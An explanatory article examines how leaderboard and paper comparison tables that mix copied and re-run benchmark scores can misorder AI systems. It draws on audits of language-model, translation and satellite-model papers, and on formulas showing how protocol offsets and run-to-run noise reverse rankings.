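# How reliable are leaderboard comparisons built from numbers copied out of earlier papers

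## What a comparison table built from copied numbers contains

Researchers in artificial intelligence measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, games or tasks on which anyone can score a system. A paper that introduces a new model or method usually has a comparison table, with a column for each system and a row for each benchmark. Public leaderboards keep a running list of such scores. Authors can train or test the earlier systems again themselves, which gives re-run baselines, or take scores from other papers, company reports and leaderboards, which gives copied numbers. Many tables mix the two. The mixture may put the systems in the wrong order, which can also mislead forecasters and safety researchers who work from published scores.

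### One table, thirteen sources

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a language model that anyone can download, into an assistant called Rufus-Air. The paper's main table compares Rufus-Air with nine other models on 20 benchmarks and labels the source of every copied number. The team tested Rufus-Air and three of the other models themselves, under one setup. For the remaining six models, they copied 58 scores from 13 sources, and the other 62 cells contain only a dash.

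The column for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, has 14 scores, only three of which come from OpenAI. Five come from the model card of Qwen3.5 and three from the report on Solar Open, both competing models. One comes from NVIDIA and two from leaderboards. The column therefore combines figures from six organizations, each with its own way of running a test.

Sources sometimes give different scores for the same model. AIME 25 is the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, with 30 short-answer problems. For Qwen3.5-122B, Chang and colleagues found 92.92 percent in a model card from Red Hat, 90.36 in a report from NVIDIA and 89.48 in one from Li Auto, and used 90.4 in their table. The Red Hat card is for a compressed release of the model, so its figure may not be directly comparable. The spread is 3.44 points, or about one problem in thirty. GPT-OSS-120B has 92.5 on the same row, so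 Qwen3.5 ranks first of the ten models with Red Hat's figure and second with either of the other two.

The disagreement over GPT-OSS-120B is larger. On Multi-challenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, NVIDIA reported 58.29, while the benchmark owner's leaderboard lists 45.34. A revision to the benchmark explains at least part of the gap. The owner replaced 54 questions and the model that judges the answers on 3 February 2026, and the 45.34 comes from the revised version. The choice of source again determines which model ranks higher. Chang and colleagues measured NVIDIA's model, Nemotron 3 Super, at 50.7 and placed it beside the copied 45.3, which puts Nemotron ahead. NVIDIA's own report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), gives 55.23 for Nemotron and 58.29 for GPT-OSS, which reverses the order.

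A similar reversal occurs on the airline part of Tau2-Bench, in which a model handles customer-service conversations while a second model plays the customer. NVIDIA reported 56.25 for Nemotron and 66.0 for Qwen3.5. Chang and colleagues copied the 66.0 but tested Nemotron themselves and got 86.0, which turned Qwen3.5's lead of almost 10 points into a 20-point lead for Nemotron. They had rebuilt the test on their own software and used Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer, while NVIDIA did not say which model played the customer in its test. These figures do not show whether Nemotron or Qwen3.5 would score higher under a single setup.

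The Amazon team disclosed more about how it built its table than most authors do. They bold only the best of the four scores they measured themselves, and they describe the whole table as "a comparison with publicly reported results, not a comparison under a common setup". They also flag a cell they had to guess at. Sarvam, the developer of one model, printed its AIME score as "88.3 (96.7)" in a row labelled as using tools, without explaining which figure was which, and the Amazon team took the lower one.

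NVIDIA's table is also partly copied. NVIDIA used official scores for rival models where these existed, and otherwise took figures from public aggregators or ran the test itself. A number can therefore pass through two or three reports before it reaches a reader, and lose some of its description each time.

### Why authors copy

The clearest reason to copy numbers is the cost of rerunning the baselines. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), and its average cost per evaluation ranges from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one agent on eight such benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in model provider fees. At that rate, running ten baselines once would cost about $8,000, and running each five times to see how much the scores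 vary would cost about $40,000.

Some tests cost far more. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real software bugs, and *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass at several hundred dollars. In the same paper, one pass over a related benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that SWE-bench Verified can cost thousands of dollars for some models and notes that this affects small academic groups most. Comparisons that require training a competing model from scratch cost much more still. Türkoğlu (2026) observes in *The novelty exposed* that each additional pre-training run of a large language model costs a full training budget.

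In other cases nobody outside the developer can run the rival model, because the developer has not released the code or the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Copying is then the only option. Türkoğlu found copied scores in 22 of 40 technical reports on openly released models, so copying is common even where the models are easy to get. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, and these fill only 23.3 percent of the grid, so an author who wants a particular score often has to take whatever source exists.

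A reasonable argument for copying is that a re-run can be worse than the original. OpenAI (2017) examined ten popular re-implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found subtle bugs in six, some of which inflated the reported score. OpenAI's own engineers made a similar mistake. Their program used the wrong weight for green when it converted the game Seaquest to grayscale, which erased the fish that the player has to deal with and made the agent do badly. Researchers who re-run a rival's method have little incentive to hunt for bugs that hold it back, whereas a copied score at least comes from people who wanted the method to do well. Even when every system is re-run on the same test, some may not get a fair chance.

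Reviewers' requests for more columns encourage copying, as cost does. In the reviewing guidelines collected in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), the AAAI conference asks whether a paper has appropriate baselines, and two language-processing conferences ask whether the baselines are strong. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the criticisms in reviews of 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The most common complaint about experiments was insufficient or weak baselines. Authors in the 2025 round had about two weeks to respond, but copying a column takes only an afternoon.

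### Agents, returns and runs

Reinforcement learning is a useful field for studying these tables because many of its systems are small enough to train repeatedly. In this branch of AI, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and after each step it observes what happens and receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of rewards over one attempt, often with later rewards given less weight. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and training adjusts it to increase the expected return.

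Three families of benchmark recur in this literature. In Atari games such as Seaquest and H.E.R.O., the agent sees the screen and controls a joystick, and its return is the game score. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, agents control simple robot bodies. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat running creature, and Swimmer is a chain of links in a fluid. Each earns reward mainly by moving forward. In offline benchmarks, the agent learns a policy from a fixed data set of recorded behavior, perhaps from a skilled or half-trained controller, without any practice of its own. Researchers then usually score the policy in the live environment.

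A run is one complete training of an agent or, for a language model, one complete pass over a test. Chance affects an agent's initial weights, its exploratory moves and the starting positions in the environment. The computer draws these from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds give different scores even when everything else is identical. Language models' scores also vary, because the models usually pick their words partly at random. Chang and colleagues scored the finished Rufus-Air at 90.0 on AIME 25 in one evaluation and 88.3 in another that used a different number of samples.

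The evaluation protocol is every choice that affects how a trained system is scored. It includes the software version, the test episodes or prompts, the time limits, which saved copy of the agent is evaluated, and how the results are averaged. For Tau2-Bench, it also includes the model that plays the customer. If two protocols give the same system different scores, the difference is the protocol offset, which analysts often treat as a constant.

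Raw returns are hard to combine across tasks because each environment has its own scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared several algorithms on four MuJoCo bodies. DDPG averaged a return of 5,037 on HalfCheetah and 31 on Swimmer, while TRPO averaged about 1,255 and 214. TRPO did better on three of the four bodies, but DDPG has the higher plain average across all four, 2,071 to 1,876, because HalfCheetah's large returns dominate the average.

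The usual remedy is the normalized score:

normalized score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

Here "random" is the score an agent gets by acting at random, and "reference" is the score of a competent player or policy, often a human for Atari and an expert policy for simulated robots. Suppose random play in some game scores 200 points and a practiced human scores 5,200. An agent with 3,200 points has a normalized score of (3,200 − 200) / (5,200 − 200) = 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, meaning it is 60 percent of the way from the random score to the human score. Many papers multiply this by 100 and report 60.

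Subtracting the random score matters because some games give points even to an agent that acts at random. OpenAI advised researchers to compare every agent with random play after noticing how easily random movements in H.E.R.O. could be mistaken for early learning. Normalizing the 2017 results, with PPO (a third algorithm from that study) as the reference and zero in place of the random scores, gives TRPO an average of 1.14 and DDPG 0.77. This reverses their order, which now matches the count of tasks won. However, every normalized number depends on two extra measurements, the random score and the reference score, and a table that combines numbers normalized with different reference scores is no longer on one scale.

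### That it works, that it wins, and by how much

A reader may take from a table that a method works, that it beats another method, or that it beats it by a certain amount. These claims need increasingly strong evidence. It helps to split a reported score into parts:

reported score = average under a standard protocol + protocol offset + luck of the runs

If the same team tests systems A and B under one protocol, the offsets cancel when they subtract one score from the other, and the measured gap differs from the true gap only by chance. If they test A but copy B's score from an earlier paper, the difference between the two offsets stays in the result, and running A more times will not remove it.

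A copied number is often good enough to show that a system works at all. All three sources report that Qwen3.5-122B solves roughly nine in ten AIME problems, and no plausible dispute over protocol would overturn the conclusion that it can do competition mathematics. Showing that a method inside the system helps, such as a new training technique, requires comparing the system with and without that method, and a rival's published score is no substitute. Türkoğlu makes this point about finished models, noting that a comparison shows which scored higher under the stated conditions but not which of many simultaneous changes was responsible. Chang and colleagues partly get around this by testing two other models that started from the same base as Rufus-Air, so that differences reflect the later training.

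A claim that one system beats another needs a gap larger than the offsets and luck combined. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) describes a memory system for language models that would rank third of six on published numbers, 7.5 points behind the leader. The system's developers found that raising one of their own settings, the number of times the system may ask again before it answers, from zero to three added 8.9 points. They did not know whether the other teams had used comparable settings, so they declined to read the table as a ranking. This seems right, and the systems ranked below theirs might also be better than they look.

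To tell how much one system beats another, a reader needs the offsets to be zero or known, and also needs a measure of how much scores vary by chance. Most tables print only a single figure with no range. For DDPG's score of 5,037 on HalfCheetah, Henderson and colleagues gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 3,664 to 6,574. The procedure that produces such an interval would capture the true average in 95 percent of repeated experiments. With a range that wide, a lead of a few hundred points over DDPG's score is very weak evidence that a system is better.

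The offset can differ from model to model, so measuring it once and subtracting it from every copied number is unreliable. Chang and colleagues tested four models on the retail part of Tau2-Bench with different simulated customers. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the customer raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 57.0 to 80.7, a gain of 23.7 points. The same replacement raised INTELLECT-3, which was built from the same base model, from 68.4 to 75.7, a gain of only 7.3 points, so the two models changed places. Adding the 23.7 points measured on GLM-4.5-Air to INTELLECT-3's older score would have predicted 92.1, which is 16.4 points too high.

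## How often numbers are copied, and how far reported scores disagree

How much the reversals in the Rufus-Air table matter depends on how often authors copy scores and how often copied scores differ from scores from new runs. Researchers have begun to measure both, mostly by using language models to extract the contents of large numbers of papers.

### How many papers copy

Türkoğlu found that 22 of 40 randomly sampled technical reports copied comparison scores. He started from the 171 language model designs in the Hugging Face transformers library, a widely used collection of model code, as of 13 November 2026. The documentation for 80 of them linked to no paper. The other 91 linked to 82 different papers, of which 64 were eligible because they named the model, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than a single component. Türkoğlu drew 40 of these, sampling at random within each period.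 Because the sample covers nearly two thirds of the eligible reports, the sampling error on the 55 percent that copied is only about ten percentage points either way. But the sample leaves out the 80 designs without a linked paper, which are the least documented.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report separately from the same instructions. They had to support each answer with a verbatim quote and a page number, and a script checked that the quote appeared in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. On whether a report copied scores, the two coders gave the same answer for about 33 of the 40 reports. Coders who guess will also agree some of the time, so Türkoğlu gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders reached:

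kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.73, which implies that the coders would have matched on about 35 percent of reports by luck: (0.825 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.73. It was 0.77 for whether a report re-ran its comparison models and 0.78 for whether it stated more than one run. These figures are respectable, but no human has checked the coding. The script confirms only that a quote exists, and two language models may misread a sentence in the same way. The count of 22 could easily be off by a few reports.

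The codes for individual reports suggest that most copying happens in tables that mix copied and re-run scores. Of the 22 reports that copied scores, 19 also re-ran some of their comparison models. Eight of the 40 reports re-ran their comparison models under one setup. The coders recorded no answer on copying for 11 reports, and 22 of the remaining 29 (76 percent) copied scores. One of the 11 is the report on Solar Open, from which Chang and colleagues took three of the scores for GPT-OSS-120B. A reader who looks up those three scores in that report may still be unable to tell who measured them.

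Of the eight full re-runs, four are among the ten reports from 2025 and two are among the 14 from 2024. That may be an improvement, but the counts are too small to be sure. Reporting of repeated runs shows no sign of improvement. Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave a spread across runs, and all four date from before 2024.

Researchers were copying scores from earlier papers before today's language models existed. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) manually annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Papers rarely included copied scores before 2015, but nearly 40 percent did in 2019 and 2020. The true share may be higher, because the annotators counted a paper as copying only if they found evidence of it.

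The translation systems in that audit are obsolete, but it includes an unusually clean test of how much text processing alone can change a score. Nearly all the papers used BLEU, a 100-point score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Marie and colleagues took the translations of one Chinese-to-English system, Volctrans, and scored them again after processing the text in ways that researchers commonly use. The score rose from 36.6 to 39.5 when they standardized the punctuation and split the text into smaller units. Volctrans had come fourth on BLEU in a 2020 competition in which the top five systems all scored between 35.9 and 36.9. An author who copied the 39.5 into a table of competition scores would have placed Volctrans well ahead of the top-scoring system, even though its translations were the same.

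Differences in training data have a similar effect. Marie and colleagues trained their own English-to-German system twice, first leaving out sentences longer than 120 word fragments and then those longer than 60. The score fell from 30.9 to 26.6. Papers rarely mention this filter because it is so common. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5 percent of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that had used different data.

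Copying also rules out a standard statistical check. To test whether a gap between two translation systems is more than luck, researchers repeatedly draw random sets of test sentences and score both systems on each set. This requires both systems' translations, which are not included with a copied score. The check matters because one bad sentence can change BLEU a lot. When Marie and colleagues replaced the last sentence of one system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, its score dropped from 25.5 to 18.7, yet the test found no significant difference between the two versions.

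Undeclared copying also occurs elsewhere in machine learning. SMOTE, a 2002 method, creates artificial examples of rare cases so that a program can learn to recognize them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 57 papers that use SMOTE as a baseline. One took its baseline numbers from an earlier paper. Another disclosed that it used the same data sets as a predecessor, but not that it had copied the baseline results. Thirteen of the 57 have no table comparing the new method's score with SMOTE's on each data set, so a reader could not detect copying by comparing papers.

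### How far published scores disagree

The most direct evidence on disagreement comes from research on geospatial foundation models, which are large models trained on satellite images and adapted by other researchers to tasks like mapping crops or floods. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, collected 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 and used two language models to extract 11,488 results. They grouped results only if the model, benchmark, metric, type of evaluation and share of training data all matched. They excluded generic baselines. They also excluded object-detection tests, because papers use the same metric name for different calculations in those tests.

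Only 252 of the resulting groups contained scores from at least two papers. In 47 of them (18.7 percent), the highest and lowest scores differed by 5 points or more. In 18 (7.1 percent) they differed by 10 or more, and in 6 by more than 20. The share was similar when the audit was restricted to 87 papers from major venues, with a gap of at least 5 points in 21 of 106 groups (19.8 percent).

One of the largest gaps is for CROMA, a model that combines radar and optical images. Its published scores on a test of mapping cashew plantations range from 30.1 to 62.2. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over land types. The 62.2 comes from the paper that introduced the SatDiFuser model. That paper also has unusually high scores for two other models on this test.

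| Model | Lowest published score | Score in the SatDiFuser paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROMA | 30.1 | 62.2 | 32.1 |
| DOFA | 27.7 | 53.9 | 26.2 |
| Satlas | 25.1 | 49.1 | 24.0 |

The gap looks like an offset caused by different test protocols. A model of this kind needs a decoder, an extra part that turns its internal features into a map. The SatDiFuser team used a decoder called UPerNet, but Corley and colleagues could not tell from the papers whether the other teams had used a matching one. Both columns put the models in the same order, so each may be a fair ranking on its own, but mixing them can reverse that order. Someone who measured Satlas at 49.1 and copied 30.1 for CROMA would conclude that Satlas is 19 points better, although both columns put CROMA ahead.

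The ten largest gaps in the audit fall into four clusters. Three are the ones in the table, and three more are between the same two papers on a test of detecting changes in a landscape. Two are for GPT-4o, where one pair of papers disagrees on two tests (43.5 against 88.8 on one of them), but it is unclear whether they used the same prompts or the same version of the model. The last two involve a single paper that is unclear about how its authors adapted the models. The 47 large gaps are therefore probably not 47 separate mistakes. A few papers with unusual protocols may account for many of them, and anyone who copies from one such paper can end up with a whole column of misleading scores.

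The extraction was fairly accurate. Five annotators checked 37 of the papers and agreed with 89.3 percent of the extracted fields. They were less sure about individual results, where a majority endorsed 30 of 35. Most disputes concerned the type of evaluation or the share of training data, and few concerned the score. This makes the count of large gaps slightly less reliable, because a wrong label could group two different experiments together. Corley and colleagues also note that the gaps do not prove that anyone failed to replicate a result.

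### What close agreement is worth

Within each of the 252 groups, reported scores differ by a median of only 0.1 points. This could mean that other teams usually reproduce published results, or that they usually copy them.

Luck alone should produce larger gaps than this. Corley and colleagues put the usual variation between seeds at about 1 point. If two teams each ran the same experiment once, and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, their scores would fall within 0.1 points of each other less than one time in ten. For half of all pairs to agree that closely, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.1. Copying is the simplest explanation for much of the agreement. Seven papers report a score for the Scale-MAE model on one test, and Corley and colleagues point out that a repeated score does not show that each team re-ran the experiment. The Satlas score of 25.1 appears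 in two papers, and it is unclear which decoder produced it.

Some of the matching scores may still come from independent runs, because some evaluations involve no random training. In one, a program labels each new image by finding the most similar labeled images. Two careful teams using the same released weights could get the same score to the decimal.

As a rough calculation, suppose that every group is either a pure copy or a pair of independent runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. For the median gap to be 0.1, a little under half of the groups must be copies. If all the gaps of 5 points or more are in the other groups, about a third of those groups disagree by that much, nearly twice the published 18.7 percent. The assumption is crude, and the real share could be well below a third. But agreement between papers is weak evidence that a score is right unless the reader knows that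 both teams measured it.

### Most results have a single reporter

Few results have a second published figure, copied or not. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined scores from leaderboards, developers and testing tools, largely through a shared repository called Every Eval Ever. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2 percent had results from only one party.

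Large leaderboards test thousands of obscure models, which probably pushes this figure up. More organizations report scores for famous models and popular tests. Nineteen organizations have reported results for GPT-5, and on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, 41.4 percent of the 401 models have scores from at least two organizations. Scores that come only from a model's own developer are most common on tests of AI agents (15.1 percent) and rare on safety tests (0.8 percent). Even so, the great majority of entries have no second score that could reveal an offset.

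Reuel and colleagues count two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's scale, which is 5 points on a 100-point test. They report that scores from different parties diverge in 7.2 percent of model-benchmark pairings and 51.9 percent of metric groups. They present these figures as equivalent, but the denominators are different. About 900 pairings had results from more than one party, and at least one metric diverged in about 65 of them. There were only 181 metric groups, because a group exists only where several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and 94 of them diverged.

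Each metric group belongs to a single pairing, so at most 181 of the 900 pairings contained scores that could be compared. In the rest, the organizations had apparently reported different metrics. For example, the collection keeps ordinary accuracy on MMLU-Pro separate from a version that one group calculates only for answers with written-out reasoning. Such pairings cannot diverge, but they count in the denominator of the 7.2 percent and so lower it. The 51.9 percent is the better measure of how often two organizations disagree when they report the same metric.

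That is much higher than the 18.7 percent for satellite models, even though both audits use a threshold of about 5 points. One likely reason is that leaderboard operators usually test the models themselves, whereas papers often contain scores copied from other papers, which match automatically.

The 51.9 percent probably also includes false disagreements. In a sample, the software that matched up names was right for 98.3 percent of model names and 86.7 percent of metrics, but only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. If it treats two different benchmarks as one, it can create a false disagreement. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 percent in results from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent in results from Arcadia Impact, a testing organization. Llama 3.2 is a family of models ranging from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may well belong to different models. Chance can also push a difference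 past the threshold, since two extra correct answers are enough on a test with 30 problems.

When two scores disagree, readers can seldom find out why, because 96.5 percent of the results in the collection lack either the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) or the maximum answer length. On 180 pairings with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outsiders' included 16.6 percent of them.

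Differences in scoring rules are sometimes enough to explain a gap between reported scores. *Rollout Cards* (2026) catalogues 37 discrepancies in how researchers report the success, cost and speed of AI agents. In five of them, the same output is scored in two ways, and in 12, the same metric name is used for different calculations. The catalogue is a collection of cases, so it cannot show how common such discrepancies are.

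### Leaderboards that people and programs fill in

Until 2025 the best-known public source of copied numbers was Papers With Code, a free website that linked research papers to their code and gathered their results into leaderboards. One of its creators, cited by Coursera, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards on the site. Volunteers could add and edit entries, and the site's developers built software to extract results from papers.

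No published audit seems to have measured how many of the entries were wrong. Such mistakes do appear to occur in papers' own tables. In the satellite audit, Corley and colleagues found that one paper's scores for the ResNet-50 network match an earlier paper's scores for the smaller ResNet-18. Someone may have copied the right numbers under the wrong name, but they could not determine which network had produced the scores.

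Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, published by a site that hopes to replace it, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July. The old data remain public, but the live leaderboards are gone. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face wrote in 2026 that he was trying to revive the service, using AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards while he verifies the results himself.

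AI extraction makes such a service much cheaper to run, but the satellite audit suggests that it will make mistakes about the conditions that produced a score. The programs there usually got the score itself right, and the disputes were mainly over those conditions. A leaderboard that lists only a model, a test and a number leaves out the conditions, which are the hardest part to extract. Another risk is that AI agents now help to write the papers. *PaperAnchor* (2026) found 4.3 errors per 100 numbers in a random sample of figures from AI writing agents.

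Survey articles also spread copied scores. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) cite 90.0 percent for GPT-4o and 84.0 percent for Gemini on a reasoning test, each from a different source. They warn that such figures are very sensitive to how researchers prompt the model, but a reader who wants a quick comparison will probably conclude that GPT-4o leads by six points.

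### Marking each score as copied or re-run

Corley and colleagues propose that authors mark every baseline in a table as copied or re-run. Authors would give the source and its protocol for each copied score, and the settings used for each re-run. If a re-run differs greatly from the original result, they should say so and not quietly replace the old number. Türkoğlu proposes a similar rule for language model reports. Marie and colleagues went further in 2021 and recommended that authors not compare copied scores at all unless a tool guarantees that everyone calculated them the same way.

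Labelling a number as copied takes no computing time, but it requires tracing where the number came from and how its source measured it. The missing settings in Reuel and colleagues' collection suggest that finding out how it was measured will often be impossible. Authors may also fear that a table full of "copied" marks looks weaker. Türkoğlu makes this point about admitting that a claim is untested, but accepts the weaker statement because it is accurate.

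Experience in machine translation suggests that labelling scores as copied will not be enough unless papers also give the protocol. Most of the translation papers that copied scores acknowledged it, but many still drew conclusions from unsound comparisons. From 2018 researchers had a free tool, SacreBLEU, which calculates BLEU scores in a standard way and prints a short code recording the settings, so that scores with the same code are comparable. By 2020 its use was growing, but some authors still copied scores without it, compared its scores with those from other tools, or left out the code. Türkoğlu concedes there is no evidence yet that the newer rules would improve reports.

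The clearest sign of adoption is the Rufus-Air report, where Chang and colleagues use colored source labels to distinguish scores from the model's developer, a competitor's report and a leaderboard. They prefer the developer's own figure unless the benchmark's owner has published a score, which overrides all others. For this reason, they did not use NVIDIA's higher Multi-challenge score for GPT-OSS-120B. They also left out any number reported without the benchmark's version, even if it was the developer's own. Rules like these leave some cells empty, which may be one reason other authors have been slow to adopt them.

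## The probability that a fresh run reverses a ranking

Two published scores for the same system can differ by several points without changing any ranking if the next system's score is far enough away. How often a comparison shows the wrong order depends on the true gap between the systems, the random variation between runs and the protocol offset, and a short formula connects them.

### Luck alone

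Suppose that system A truly scores Δ higher than system B under one protocol. Each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and a team averages n runs of each system. Averaging divides the standard deviation by √n, and the variances of the two averages add up when the team subtracts one from the other. The measured gap therefore centers on Δ with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The order is wrong whenever the measured gap falls below zero. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and every run is independent,

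probability of the wrong order = Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Suppose the true gap between two systems is 0.05 in normalized score and the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.10. With five runs of each system, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √0.4 = 0.063. The true gap is 0.79 standard deviations above zero, so the chance of measuring the wrong order is Φ(−0.79), or about 21 percent. With 20 runs of each system, the standard deviation falls to 0.032 and the chance of the wrong order to about 6 percent.

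A fresh experiment reverses a published ranking more often than a single experiment gets the ranking wrong, because either experiment can be the wrong one. If each is wrong with probability p, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 34 percent with five runs each and 11 percent with 20, even if both teams are careful and use the same software.

The normal assumption is often reasonable. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that it described the fluctuations well on five tasks. It is less reliable for reinforcement learning agents, which sometimes fail to learn anything in one run out of several. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that such departures from normality can make the calculated error rates inaccurate, so the 21 percent figure is approximate.

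Showing that a gap is real is a stricter goal than getting the order right most of the time. By the usual standard, a test should detect a real gap 80 percent of the time and report a gap that doesn't exist 5 percent of the time. Meeting that standard takes 63 runs of each system in this example. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same standard to reinforcement learning for language models, with a measured noise of about 0.05 per run. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, while 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99.

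Some researchers run only a few seeds and rely on a significance test to rule out luck. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives a way to calculate how often significant results point the wrong way and how much they exaggerate the true difference. In the five-run example, the measured gap passes the test only about 12 percent of the time. About 2 percent of the passing gaps point the wrong way, but on average they are about three times the true gap, because a gap this small passes only when luck enlarges it. A reader who copies a passing gap will probably get the order right but will badly overestimate the improvement.

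### Offsets do not average out

Suppose the team copies B's score from a paper whose protocol adds 0.10 to it. The measured gap then averages 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the comparison will usually show B ahead. The table gives the chance of the wrong order, assuming the copied score averages as many runs as the new one.

| Runs per system | Same protocol | Copied baseline with an offset of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
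| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% |
| 20 | 6% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

More runs reduce noise but don't change the offset, so they help only if the offset is smaller than the true gap. If it is larger, more runs make the wrong ranking more likely. A significance test doesn't prevent this. With five runs, the difference is significant as often as before, about 12 percent of the time, but about 98 percent of those significant results now favor the wrong model. Changing the simulated customer moved one model's Tau2-Bench score by 23.7 points, so an offset of 0.10 is not extreme.

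Copying scores causes a second problem even when the protocols match. The team can reduce the random error in its own system's score by running A more times, but this does not reduce the error in B's copied score. If B's score averages five runs, the chance of the wrong order in the example never falls below about 13 percent.

Extra runs also fail to remove some errors within a single laboratory. Bouthillier and colleagues retrained small models, all from before 2021, on two image tasks, two language tasks and a task of predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source of chance at a time, with 200 runs for each source within training. The choice of examples for the training and test data contributed the most variance. The random initial weights usually contributed less than half as much, and the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning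 rate) contributed about as much as the weights. Papers that repeat an experiment with several seeds often vary only the weights, so they probably understate how much the result would change if another group ran the experiment.

Runs that share a choice, such as one set of hyperparameters, also share its error. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of k such runs as

variance = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

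where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of runs. More runs shrink the σ²/k part toward zero, but the rest grows toward ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs are worth about as much as two independent ones. The experiments contained a case like this. Even on the task where varying only the initial weights worked best, the average of many runs was about as precise as two runs with everything varied, including a new hyperparameter search for each. The protocol behind a copied score is also a choice that all its runs share.

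### The best of several results

Some papers report the best of several runs, which raises their scores through luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives a short proof. If F(x) is the chance that one result falls below x, the chance that all N results do is F(x) to the power N, which is smaller whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1. The best of N is therefore higher on average than a single result if results vary at all. For normal noise, the expected excess grows with the number of runs, from 0.56σ for the best of two to 1.16σ for the best of five and 1.87σ for the best of 20. With σ = 0.10, a baseline paper that reports its best of five runs gains about 0.12, more than the offset in the table above.

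Copying from the top of a leaderboard has the same effect, because the model in first place was probably lucky on those particular questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, from the results of 173 models on its 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks, ranked all the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on each set exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled this excess down to match the noise of the full test. This lowered the tied leaders' score by 0.9 points, from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

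Each leader kept first place in only about 30 percent of the random sets, and the model ranked third took it in 26 percent. On 14 benchmarks the adjustment ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. When authors copy a leader's score and report an ordinary average for their own system, the inflation makes the comparison harder on their system. If they also choose the best of their own versions on the test, the inflation works in their favor.

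The way a paper summarizes many tasks can also bias its score. Papers on Atari agents often report the median score across games, so that one huge score does not dominate. Suppose an agent's true normalized scores on three games are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0, which makes the true median 0.2. If luck independently moves each of the two low scores to 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance, the median of the three is always the higher of those two. It is 0.3 three times in four and 0.1 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. More runs per game reduce both the luck and the bias.

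Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how the number of runs biases the median score on 26 Atari games. For an agent called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while SPR's lead over a rival was 0.08. The direction and size of the bias depended on the agent, so readers cannot apply a standard correction. Medians copied from papers with different numbers of runs are therefore not quite the same measure, even if everything else matches.

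### Many papers, one wrong baseline

If every team measured the baseline itself, some errors would raise its score and others would lower it, and the literature as a whole would come closer to the truth. Teams that copy the same score all share its error. Suppose ten teams each propose a method that is truly 0.05 worse than a baseline, and all copy a baseline score that is 0.10 too low. With five runs behind every score, each team has a 79 percent chance of appearing to win, so about eight of the ten papers will report an improvement. Their agreement is not strong evidence of an improvement, because the same mistake explains all eight results.

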